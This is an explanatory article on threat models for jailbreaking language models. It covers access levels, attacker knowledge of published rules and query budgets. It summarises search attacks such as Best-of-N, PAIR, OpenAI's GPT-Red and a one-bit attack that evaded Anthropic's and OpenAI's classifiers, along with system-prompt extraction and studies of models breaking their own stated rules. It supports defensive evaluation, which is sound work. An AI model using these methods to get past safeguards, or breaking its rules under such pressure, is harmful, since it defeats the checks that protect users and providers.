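# Threat models for jailbreaking: trial-and-error search and attacks that use knowledge of a model's rules

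## What a jailbreak threat model must state

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained AI model produce what its rules forbid. The models are large language models, the text-generating programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb, and some users look for ways around the refusal. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, describes early attacks that asked the model to play a character without restrictions. Later attacks use numerical optimisation, a second language model, or a conversation of many turns.

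A claim that a model resists jailbreaks means little unless it specifies the attacker. A threat model does this by stating the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, budget and exposure to detection. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies, concludes that an attack's success rate (the share of forbidden requests, or of attempts, that yield a forbidden answer) depends on the target model, the attacker's access, the settings of attack and defence, the sample of requests and the judge that marks the answers. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that clear problem statements have sped up progress in other parts of machine learning and should do the same for safeguards.

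### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers add refusal behaviour to a model. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns grammar, facts and skills at this stage, along with harmful knowledge. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the text beforehand, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, warns that filtering may also weaken the model's ability to generalise and to detect harmful content.

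Next, in safety training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using examples and feedback that favour refusing harmful requests and following the developer's rules. This makes harmful capabilities harder to reach without necessarily removing them. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the model can process some inputs that safety training did not cover, and it may answer these when it should refuse.

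A model's rules are written in a specification. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Claude's Constitution* as crucial to training and as the final authority on how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) directs the model to follow users' and developers' instructions except in categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that stays within the safety limits. Both documents rank their rules for cases where they conflict.

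Both companies acknowledge that a model's behaviour might not always match its specification. Askell and colleagues concede this about Claude, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons for the mismatch. Training may lag behind a new version of the document, it can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the document, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers in other situations.

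A business that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, which is instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss current weather conditions, plausibly so that nobody mistakes the answer for advice on flight delays. The user may not be able to see these instructions.

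Some products also have safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block forbidden ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that judges each answer together with the conversation around it. Classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. To jailbreak such a product, an attacker needs an input that gets past both the model and the classifiers, so a test of the model alone does not measure how well the product resists attack.

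### An invented example: the library assistant

Suppose a public library offers its readers a chat assistant. The assistant can search the catalogue and look up loans. Staff instruct it through the system prompt, and readers type into a chat window. Its specification has four rules:

1. Help every reader.
2. Keep borrowing records private.
3. Put staff instructions above readers' instructions.
4. Help in emergencies.

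Rule 2 requires the model to refuse a reader who asks which books a neighbour has borrowed. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give the reader the list anyway. Xu and colleagues define this formally. Let M be the safety-trained model and P_harm a request that M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T to get a new input, P_j = T(P_harm), and the model returns the response R = M(P_j). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P_harm) = true, where Judge tests whether the response fulfils the original request.

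The judge compares the response with P_harm rather than P_j, because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that P_j no longer shows what the attacker wanted. An attack therefore fails if the assistant discusses the neighbour's taste in novels but lists no loans, even if the reply sounds compliant. If the assistant gives the list to anyone who simply asks, that is a serious problem for the library but not a jailbreak.

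### Attacks by the user and attacks through outside content

The curious neighbour attacks the assistant directly. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) calls an attack direct when the user is the attacker and submits the malicious input. An attacker can also hide instructions in material that the model will read while it works for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or a document. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker is a third party who controls some of the model's input, and the user is often the victim. At the library, someone could plant instructions in the description of a donated e-book, which the assistant would read when another reader asks about that book.

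An attack's route and aim can vary independently. In a survey of attacks on AI agents (models that plan and act with tools), Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy, not if it merely diverts the model from its authorised task.

Direct and indirect attacks need separate threat models even when the forbidden output is the same. A user's message carries some authority, but Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information rather than commands. A user also reads every reply and can learn from it, while an attacker who plants text for the model to read often never sees what the model did with it.

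### The five parts

The goal is the forbidden output that would count as success. Vassilev and colleagues sort the aims of direct attacks into enabling misuse, invading privacy and violating integrity, for instance by manipulating the tools that a model calls. A threat model should be more specific, since obtaining one neighbour's loans is a different goal from obtaining every reader's. Getting a single forbidden answer is also a different goal from finding a universal jailbreak, which is one attack that works across many forbidden requests. Perez and Sharma report that in over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight of their target questions in the detail that an undefended model would give. This result is about universal jailbreaks, and an attacker who needed only one of the eight answers might have done better.

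Access is what the attacker can send, see and change. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the system. A threat model needs separate entries for knowledge of the specification, the system prompt, whether any safeguard classifiers are present and how they work, and earlier attacks. A specification may be public while the system prompt is secret, although Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that try to extract the prompt from the model.

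The budget includes the number of inputs the attacker may send (the query budget) and anything else the attack uses, such as calls to a helper model, computing time and working hours. *Fair ASR* (2026) explains why a threat model needs to state the budget. Some black-box attacks apply a fixed template, others repeatedly sample variants and gain from every extra attempt, and others run an attacker model that requires additional calls. Researchers usually test each method under its own settings, so a higher published success rate may reflect a better method or just more calls to the target. Vassilev and colleagues caution that a defender's test can also underestimate what a person with more time, resources or luck would find.

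Exposure to detection is the chance that somebody notices the attack, and what happens if they do. Providers can log and monitor use, ban accounts, verify identities and cap the number of queries. A thousand refused requests for borrowing records from a single library card would stand out, while three polite messages might not. Even an explicit threat model can omit detection. The one by Xu and colleagues covers the attacker's goals, the capabilities of attacker and defender, and a list of constraints, but has no entry for detection.

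### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An attacker with black-box access can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but cannot see its internals. Anyone with an ordinary account on a commercial chat service has this access.

An attacker with grey-box access also gets limited signals or controls. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some interfaces return these probabilities or let the user adjust how the model samples from them. When the model refuses, the probabilities can show how close it came to answering, which can't be seen from the text alone.

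An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights. They can run the model on a private machine, inspect its internal activity and calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the probability of a chosen answer. Everyone has this level of access to models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Gemma.

Recent work agrees on this outline but draws the lines between levels in different places, and the middle level is the least settled. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) treats grey-box access as a restricted form of white-box access and classes an attack called LAA as grey-box. Xu and colleagues recognise only black-box and white-box attackers, and they list the same attack as black-box with a surrogate, a stand-in model the attacker practises on. Vassilev and colleagues define the levels by the attacker's knowledge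 of the system. Their grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or might have the parameters and lack only the training data. Most jailbreak researchers would call an attacker with the parameters white-box.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat attackers who change the model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) lets its white-box attacker see the training data, alter any parameter and fine-tune the model (train it further). *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) also classes malicious fine-tuning as a white-box method. Xu and colleagues rule out fine-tuning, access to training data, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. Vassilev and colleagues list control over the model as a separate capability and include public fine-tuning services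 under it. Neither "black-box" nor "white-box" describes these services well, because a customer can retrain a model without seeing its weights.

*One Leak Away* (2025) adds a no-box level, at which the attacker cannot query the target. It also examines an attacker who has the public pretrained model that a closed model was built from. If the library had built its assistant by fine-tuning a public model, attackers would have white-box access to that model and at most black-box access to the assistant.

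Hong and colleagues treat attacks that need privileged access as distinct deployment threats, not simply as stronger versions of prompting through a public interface. This view is more useful to a tester. A threat model should list the operations open to the attacker (sending text, reading token probabilities, setting sampling controls, prefilling, fine-tuning, computing gradients) and use the three labels as shorthand, because each operation takes different resources and has its own countermeasure.

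### Access and knowledge of the rules are separate

Several definitions treat knowledge of a system as part of access to it. The white-box attacker of Vassilev and colleagues has full knowledge of the system, which can include its mitigations. Mia and colleagues give their white-box attacker "access to model internals or defense information". Combining the two does not work for a chat model's rules. Anthropic has released its constitution in full for anyone to use, and OpenAI has published the Model Spec as open source, so a black-box attacker may know the published rules by heart. An attacker who has the weights may never read the rules, because a gradient calculation needs a target answer but not the developer's reasons for forbidding it.

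There are arguments for and against publishing a model's rules. Vassilev and colleagues mention limiting public information as one measure that may make attacks harder, though it may also hinder legitimate use. OpenAI publishes its rules to invite criticism and to let outsiders tell a bug from intended behaviour. Once the rules are public, a tester should include at least one attacker who has studied them.

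A search attack tries many inputs and uses the responses to choose the next ones. In a knowledge-informed attack, the attacker designs inputs using what they know of the model's rules or their order of priority. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls one version "priority hacking", in which the attacker invents a context where some other value outranks the safety rule. This requires only the ability to send text. Both kinds of attack are possible with the least access to the model and with the most.

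| | Makes no use of the rules | Uses the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box access** | A reader rewords a refused request hundreds of times and builds on the wordings that come closest to an answer | A reader who has studied the four rules sends a few messages that set one rule against another |
| **White-box access** | A person with a copy of the weights computes which input makes a refusal least likely | A person with the weights and the rules picks a conflict between two rules, then measures inside the model which wording of it shifts the answer most |

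Grey-box attackers fall between the rows, and real attacks often fit more than one column. ReNeLLM, for example, uses a language model to rewrite requests and embed them in new scenarios. *Fair ASR* groups it with attacks that automate search, while Xu and colleagues, who sort attacks by their dominant mechanism, place it among those that rely on human-designed strategies of manipulation. Both descriptions fit. The attack uses knowledge of language models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions, not knowledge of the text of any one specification. Hong and colleagues avoid having to choose a single label by giving each attack every label that applies.

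Attackers can also be expected to mix search with knowledge of the rules because a model's behaviour can differ from its specification. An attacker who has read rule 4 knows that the library assistant ought to help in emergencies, but must still send messages to find out what it does when an emergency seems to require a borrowing record. Search can also produce knowledge. A refusal that includes a reason reveals part of a rule, and some recent systems surveyed in *Fair ASR* reuse what worked on one request in the next.

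A usable threat model for the library assistant might state that the attacker wants the current loans of one named reader, from the live assistant with its system prompt in place. The attacker can use only the public chat window, which accepts only text, and has read the four rules but not the system prompt. They can send up to 200 messages in a week, with one helper model to draft them. Staff review any conversation in which the assistant refuses three requests for records, and they can suspend the library card. If the assistant ran on an unmodified open-weight model, the attacker could also practice on a private copy, where staff couldn't see the attempts and there would be no limit on messages. But the loans are in the library's database, not in the weights, so the attacker would still have to submit the finished input through the chat window, where staff might notice it.

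## How to model an attacker who searches by trial and error

The library's attacker can send 200 messages a week and has a helper model to draft them. If the attacker doesn't use knowledge of the library's rules, how well they use those messages depends largely on the feedback they get after each one. A threat model for this attacker has to include how they produce new inputs, what feedback they get on each input, and how many inputs they can send.

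### The search loop

In a search attack, the attacker repeats a cycle of proposing an input, sending it to the target, scoring the response and basing the next proposal on whatever helped. The cycle ends when a response passes the attacker's own judge or the budget runs out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes four families of attack that follow this cycle. In the first, a program keeps a pool of inputs and a language model suggests variations on the best ones. In the second, the scores also train the model that writes the inputs. In the third, human testers go through the cycle by hand. In the fourth, the attacker uses gradients to calculate which changes to try.

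At the library, a reader might ask which books a neighbour has borrowed and get a flat refusal. The reader rewords the request and gets a reply that names no titles but confirms that the neighbour has books out. The reader then tries variations of the second wording, because it came closer to getting the titles.

A fixed list of known jailbreaks has no such loop, so testing with only a list does not represent a search attacker. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences against prompt injection, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, a benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The researchers gave their attackers a large amount of computing power to test whether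 a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so their results are weak evidence of what someone with 200 messages could do.

### Three kinds of feedback

An attacker with ordinary black-box access to a chat model gets a full text reply. The reply may give the model's reason for refusing, answer part of the request, or show that the model misunderstood it. A person or a helper model can read the reply and work out what to change.

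An attacker learns less about why an attempt failed from a numerical score, but can detect smaller improvements. Suppose one wording gives the library assistant a 0.01% chance of starting its reply with a list of loans, and another gives it a 0.02% chance. An attacker who reads only the replies would almost certainly see a refusal both times, but one who can read token probabilities would see that the second wording doubles the chance. The score is only a proxy for success, because a reply that begins cooperatively may still not contain the loans.

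The least informative feedback is a single bit, blocked or not blocked, which is often all a safeguard classifier gives. An attacker can reduce more detailed feedback to a simpler form, for example by having a judge model score a text reply from 1 to 10, but cannot recover a score or a reason from one bit.

Search stalls when the classifier blocks every attempt. After 1,000 blocked inputs, the attacker has 1,000 identical results and no grounds for preferring one input to another. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) expresses this mathematically. The average improvement from one round of selection is proportional to the covariance between a candidate's score and its chance of surviving the round. If all the scores are equal, the covariance is zero and the search drifts at random.

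Information theory gives the same result. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information only when both answers are equally likely. If the classifier lets through one input in 10,000, each query yields about 0.0015 bits on average. In practice, when Davies and colleagues tried random text against a simple classifier they had built from GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, the search never converged.

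A chat model can similarly stall an attacker's search by giving the same refusal every time, but then honest users do not learn what they are allowed to ask.

### The chance of success in n tries

The simplest search keeps nothing from one try to the next. The attacker just tries again, and the chance of success follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that one try at a request succeeds. The try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the probability that all n fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

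P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the probability that every try fails is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding. Reaching a 95% chance takes 299 tries.

The formula applies only if tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. If an assistant always gave the same answer to the same message, sending it 100 times would amount to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) names two possible sources of variation between tries: randomness in how the attack encodes the request, and randomness in the target or its defence. The formula also fails if staff suspend the library card after the third refusal, or if the attacker learns from each reply, because p then changes from one try to the next.

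Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose a tester has a large set of forbidden requests with an average p of 0.01. Every request could have p = 0.01, or half could never succeed while the other half have p = 0.02. The table gives the expected share of requests that yield a forbidden answer in each case.

| Tries per request | All requests have p = 0.01 | Half have p = 0, half have p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
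| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

With ten tries per request, few tests could distinguish the two cases. With 1,000 tries, one model has failed on practically every request and the other on half. For a given average p, unequal difficulty always lowers the attacker's success rate when there is more than one try, because the chance that all n tries fail, (1 − p)^n, is a convex function of p. Its average over unequal values of p is therefore higher than its value at their average.

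Measured results show the same pattern. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, used a small language model to write endings for 104 harmful requests and tested them on six target models, including the older open models Vicuna and Llama 2. On average, the attack succeeded on 32.7% of requests with one try, 60.0% with ten and 79.5% with 100. If every request had the same 32.7% chance of success on each try, ten tries would have succeeded on 98% of requests.

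#### Extrapolating from a small budget

A tester who can make only 100 tries per request may need to predict what an attacker could do with 10,000. Putting the average p into the formula overstates the danger, as it did for the 98%, while treating every request that never succeeded as safe understates it. A request with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance of failing on all 100 tries, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in ordinary use, where a model may give only safe responses in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

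So a tester should record the number of successes for each request, and not just the overall rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use these counts to estimate how p varies across requests. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The success rate after N tries, ASR(N), can then be predicted from the measured rate after n tries:

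ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

The exponent α depends on how many very hard requests there are, and a small α means that the success rate rises slowly with further tries. If an attacker succeeded on 60% of requests within 100 tries and α were 0.4, the predicted success rate at 1,000 tries would be 84%. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 tries to predict success at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

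They also found that more tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attacker model on the first try but better by the fifteenth. Someone who compared the two at one try per request would therefore have misjudged which works better for an attacker who keeps trying.

The estimate applies only to the attack, target, judge and set of requests that produced the counts. It also assumes that no request has p exactly 0, because a Beta distribution gives that single value zero probability. This assumption implies that the attack succeeds on every request given enough attempts, but 100 failures on a particular request cannot show whether it would.

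#### Mistakes by the judge also accumulate

The same formula applies to marking errors. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as forbidden, and these errors are independent, 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success against a model that never gave a forbidden answer.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much results can depend on the judge. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no jailbreak, 100 times each. One judge counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and all 50 requests succeeded. A second judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, counted half of the requests as successes. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

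The lower figure is still concerning, because neither judge found any successes when the model answered each request once. But Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to check the second judge against, so its 50% could be wrong too. A tester who allows many tries should have a person read the responses marked as successes.

### Repeated sampling: Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attack of this kind. The researchers took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and randomly changed their text, such as by scrambling characters and capitalizing letters. They sent up to 10,000 variants of each request and stopped when a classifier marked a response as harmful. People then reviewed the marked responses.

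Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when the researchers asked each one once, unchanged. It answered 41% within 100 variants and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered 50% within 100 variants, at a cost of $9, and 89% within 10,000. On both models, trying 100 times as many variants less than doubled the share answered, as one would expect if the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain.

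With 500 tries per request, Best-of-N's random changes succeeded on 3.5 times as many requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet as resending the original wording did, and on 22 times as many to GPT-4o. Yet when the researchers resent a successful variant, it worked only about 20% of the time. The attacker had found somewhat better wording but had also been lucky. Such a variant is enough for someone who wants one answer, but much less useful to someone who wants an input to share with others.

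Hughes and colleagues found that the negative log of the attack success rate (ASR) approximately followed a power law in the number of tries (N): −log(ASR) ≈ aN^(−b), where a and b differ between models. They fitted this curve to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to jailbreak.

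For a single request, the formula for n tries makes the chance of total failure shrink exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) checked the Best-of-N data and found that individual requests do behave this way. The power law appears only in the average across requests, which falls more slowly because a small fraction of them have an extremely low p. The paper proves that the average follows a power law only if the number of requests with p close to zero also follows one. Llama 3 8B is an exception that fits this explanation. The attack broke it on every request within the budget, so it had no such group of hard requests, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

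In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the power law holds. Under Biroli's alternative, the exponent rises as N grows, so a curve fitted to a small budget would underestimate success at a large one. That would be consistent with the low predictions of Hughes and colleagues. The alternative has five parameters and extrapolates from 100 tries or fewer to 10,000. The evidence comes from open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from adding noise to a model's internal representation of the text, which requires white-box access. For a commercial chat service, a tenfold extrapolation has better support than a hundredfold one.

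### Attacker models that rewrite prompts: PAIR

Unlike Best-of-N, PAIR uses the content of each refusal. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, in which one language model attacks another. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, explains what to improve, and writes a new prompt. The target sees each prompt without the earlier ones, so it cannot detect that a prompt is a revision of a request it refused.

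The researchers ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel for each of 100 harmful requests. Each exchange had up to three prompts, so a request took at most 90 queries. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna, 73% to Gemini Pro, 48% to GPT-4, 4% to Llama 2 and none to Claude 2. White-box gradient search succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna and needed about 256,000 queries per request.

"Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" averages its query counts over successful attacks only. On GPT-4, a successful attack took an average of 23.7 queries, but more than half the requests never succeeded. If each of those used all 90 queries allowed, the attacker used about 120 queries per jailbreak. The same calculation gives over 2,200 for Llama 2. A threat model should use these larger numbers, because an attacker does not know in advance which requests will fail, and the provider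 can see the failed attempts too.

PAIR's measured success rate also depends on how responses are judged. Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller version of PAIR on three open models, with at most nine target responses per request. On Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three, the success rate was 90% when they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, and 20% when a language model scored the content.

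### Attackers trained by self-play: GPT-Red

PAIR's attacker model never got better at attacking, since it only followed instructions and read its own conversation. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by playing against other models. Its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward.

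Each round of training gives the attacker, GPT-Red, a goal, such as getting private data out of an AI agent, and one place where it may insert text, such as a search result or an email. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defending model and then submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real attacker could not reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its original task. Training then updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent. When the researchers used only one defender, GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so they trained it against many defenders, which forced it to look for the weaknesses of each.

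GPT-Red has grey-box access, which gives it richer feedback than most outsiders would get. After a test, it may see everything the defender did, the token probabilities, and comments from judge models.

The formula for n tries assumes that the tries are independent, so it can underestimate an attacker who learns from the replies. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker model the same number of queries either as independent tries or as a sequence in which it could read each result before writing the next attack. The attacker did better with the sequence, most clearly at large numbers of queries.

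The researchers compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 indirect prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender. It did much better when it could test drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives OpenAI's figures as 84% of scenarios for GPT-Red and 13% for the human testers. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

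GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the real machine: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red then succeeded in under 4% of attempts against the new model. This is an improvement, but it measures resistance to an attacker whose methods the model had trained on. On harder sets of attacks and tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attempts.

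These results need care in a jailbreak threat model because most of them concern prompt injection, which is not always a jailbreak. GPT-Red also trained on attempts to get forbidden content, scored by how close the defender came to a maximally harmful answer, but Wallace and colleagues report that it had less practice at these and at conversations with many turns. Outsiders also do not have GPT-Red, so GPT-5.5 with the same testing tools is a better guide to what they could do. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

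### Search with one bit per query: Boundary Point Jailbreaking

GPT-Red and PAIR both depend on informative replies, but an automated search can also succeed when it learns only whether each query was blocked. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026 by the UK government's testers at UK AISI, describes an automated attack that uses this one bit per query and defeated classifiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, developers had some reason to think that a good classifier would not give an automated search enough information to make progress. UK AISI withheld some details of the method, the attack strings and the code to make misuse harder.

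Davies and colleagues tested the classifiers that screen for biological misuse in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (its Constitutional Classifiers, as of 27 November 2025) and GPT-5 (its input classifier, on 6 and 7 November). In each case they searched for a piece of text that, placed before a harmful question, stops the classifier from blocking the question. The text they found worked on a range of questions that they hadn't used in the search, which makes it a universal jailbreak.

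They scored the answers with a rubric that checks for specific technical details. "Elicitation" in the table means basic prompting techniques for drawing out a fuller answer, such as asking again. Without the attack, the average score was 0% on both systems.

| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | about 660,000 | about 800,000 |
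| Cost | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score, attack alone | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question, attack alone | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with elicitation | 68% | not reported |
| Best score in 50 tries with elicitation | 80.4% | not reported |

These are scores for the content of answers, so a 25.5% average does not mean that a quarter of the questions succeeded. The averages also leave out empty responses, so they overstate what a typical attempt would yield. The two columns do not show which company's classifier is stronger, because the researchers used somewhat different questions for each.

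Anthropic's classifiers had held up well against human attackers. In an earlier public test, participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats with a system guarded by a version of these classifiers, and they found one universal jailbreak. The automated search used about twice as many queries as that test had chats, and each query cost a twentieth of a cent. UK AISI believes the search is the first fully automated attack to succeed against these classifiers, and Anthropic said it knew of no earlier one that was also black-box.

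The low price leaves out most of the effort. Davies and colleagues needed months of research to develop the method, and UK AISI reports that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. The result shows that an expert team can get past Anthropic's classifiers, and that the cost of queries alone would not stop such a team. It does not show that less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, whom Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist, could now do the same.

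The team also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The search triggers a very large number of blocks, and UK AISI expects that these would probably get an ordinary account banned. Its main recommendation is that providers look for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as judging each exchange separately.

The search defeated only the classifier, so the researchers added a simple jailbreak that a person had found to get past the underlying model's refusals. They consider such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. They did not test classifiers whose decisions vary strongly at random. Both companies have since reproduced the attack and developed measures against it, so the scores describe the systems as they were in November 2025.

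For the library, the number of queries matters more than the price. If a similar classifier guarded its assistant, one reader limited to 200 messages a week would need more than 60 years to send 660,000 queries. With a thousand library cards, that reader would need between three and four weeks. A query budget should therefore include how many accounts the attacker can open and whether staff would notice that the accounts belong to one attacker.

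## How to model an attacker who knows the rules

A reader who has studied the library's four rules can skip random rewordings and open with a message that the rules give the assistant some reason to treat differently from a plain request for a neighbour's loans. In the formula for n tries, this knowledge raises p, the chance that a single try succeeds. Suppose an informed message had a 20% chance of success and an uninformed one had 1%. Staff review a conversation after three refusals. Within three tries, the informed reader would have a 49% chance of getting the list, and the uninformed reader would have a 3% chance.

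Those percentages are invented. How much an attacker gains from knowing the rules depends on what the attacker knows and how closely the model follows its rules.

### What an attacker can know

Published documents are the easiest source for the rules. Besides the specification, a company may publish a usage policy listing what customers may not do, which suggests what the company watches for.

A business rarely publishes its system prompt, but an attacker can often recover much of it. *Just Ask* (2026) tested extraction on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, using system prompts the researchers already knew, and scored how close the extracted text was to the original in meaning. The average score was 0.719 with no defence. It fell to 0.587 when the system prompt described the known extraction techniques and how to respond to them, but the score for every model stayed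 above 0.5.

An attacker can also infer priorities from refusals. A library reader could ask for their own loan records, then their child's, then a neighbour's, and note where the refusals begin. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of inference by using a guardrail's observed inputs and outputs to build a stand-in that approximates its decisions. Some models display their reasoning before they answer, which may reveal the rule they are applying. In tests of prompt injection, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that attacks were stronger when the attacker could read the defending model's reasoning.

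Each source can mislead the attacker in its own way.

| Source | What the attacker learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Specification or usage policy | The rules the developer intended | Training may have produced different behaviour |
| Leaked system prompt | The instructions for one product | The model may have left out or made up parts of the text |
| Observed refusals | How the system treated the requests sent so far | A safeguard classifier may have caused the refusal, or another context may change the result |
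| The model's own account of its rules | What the model states when asked | The model may not behave as it states |

### The written rule and the trained behaviour

A specification affects a model's answers mainly through training, so an attack can succeed only against the behaviour that training produced. If the library's rules left it unclear whether an emergency outranks privacy, but the assistant had learned to withhold borrowing records whatever the reason, a message that exploited that ambiguity by claiming an emergency would fail. The same message would succeed if the rules clearly put privacy first but the assistant had learned to give way to anyone in distress.

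A model can break a written rule even when the rule is in its instructions. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, tested customer-service agents whose instructions included an airline's policy on matters such as cancellations. As one defence, the researchers told the agents that the policy outranked everything else and that the user's messages had the lowest priority. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70% to 57.5% against GPT-4o, but rose slightly against Llama 3.3 70B, from 67.5% to 70%.

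An attacker can easily ask a model for its rules, but the answers may not predict its behaviour well. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models when they would refuse requests in each of 45 categories of harm, then sent them such requests in fresh conversations and calculated how often their behaviour matched their stated rules. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.80, GPT-4.1 0.55, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.29 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.25. In most mismatches, the model had said it would refuse every request in a category but then complied. The score for o4-mini leaves out 13 categories for which its policy was too vague to test, often because it declined to describe one.

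Low consistency does not mean that a model is easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, then complied with all ten such requests, including one for a post promoting Hinduism. It broke its own stated rule, but its developer may have no such rule. Mittal's questions may also have pushed the models towards firmer commitments than they would otherwise make.

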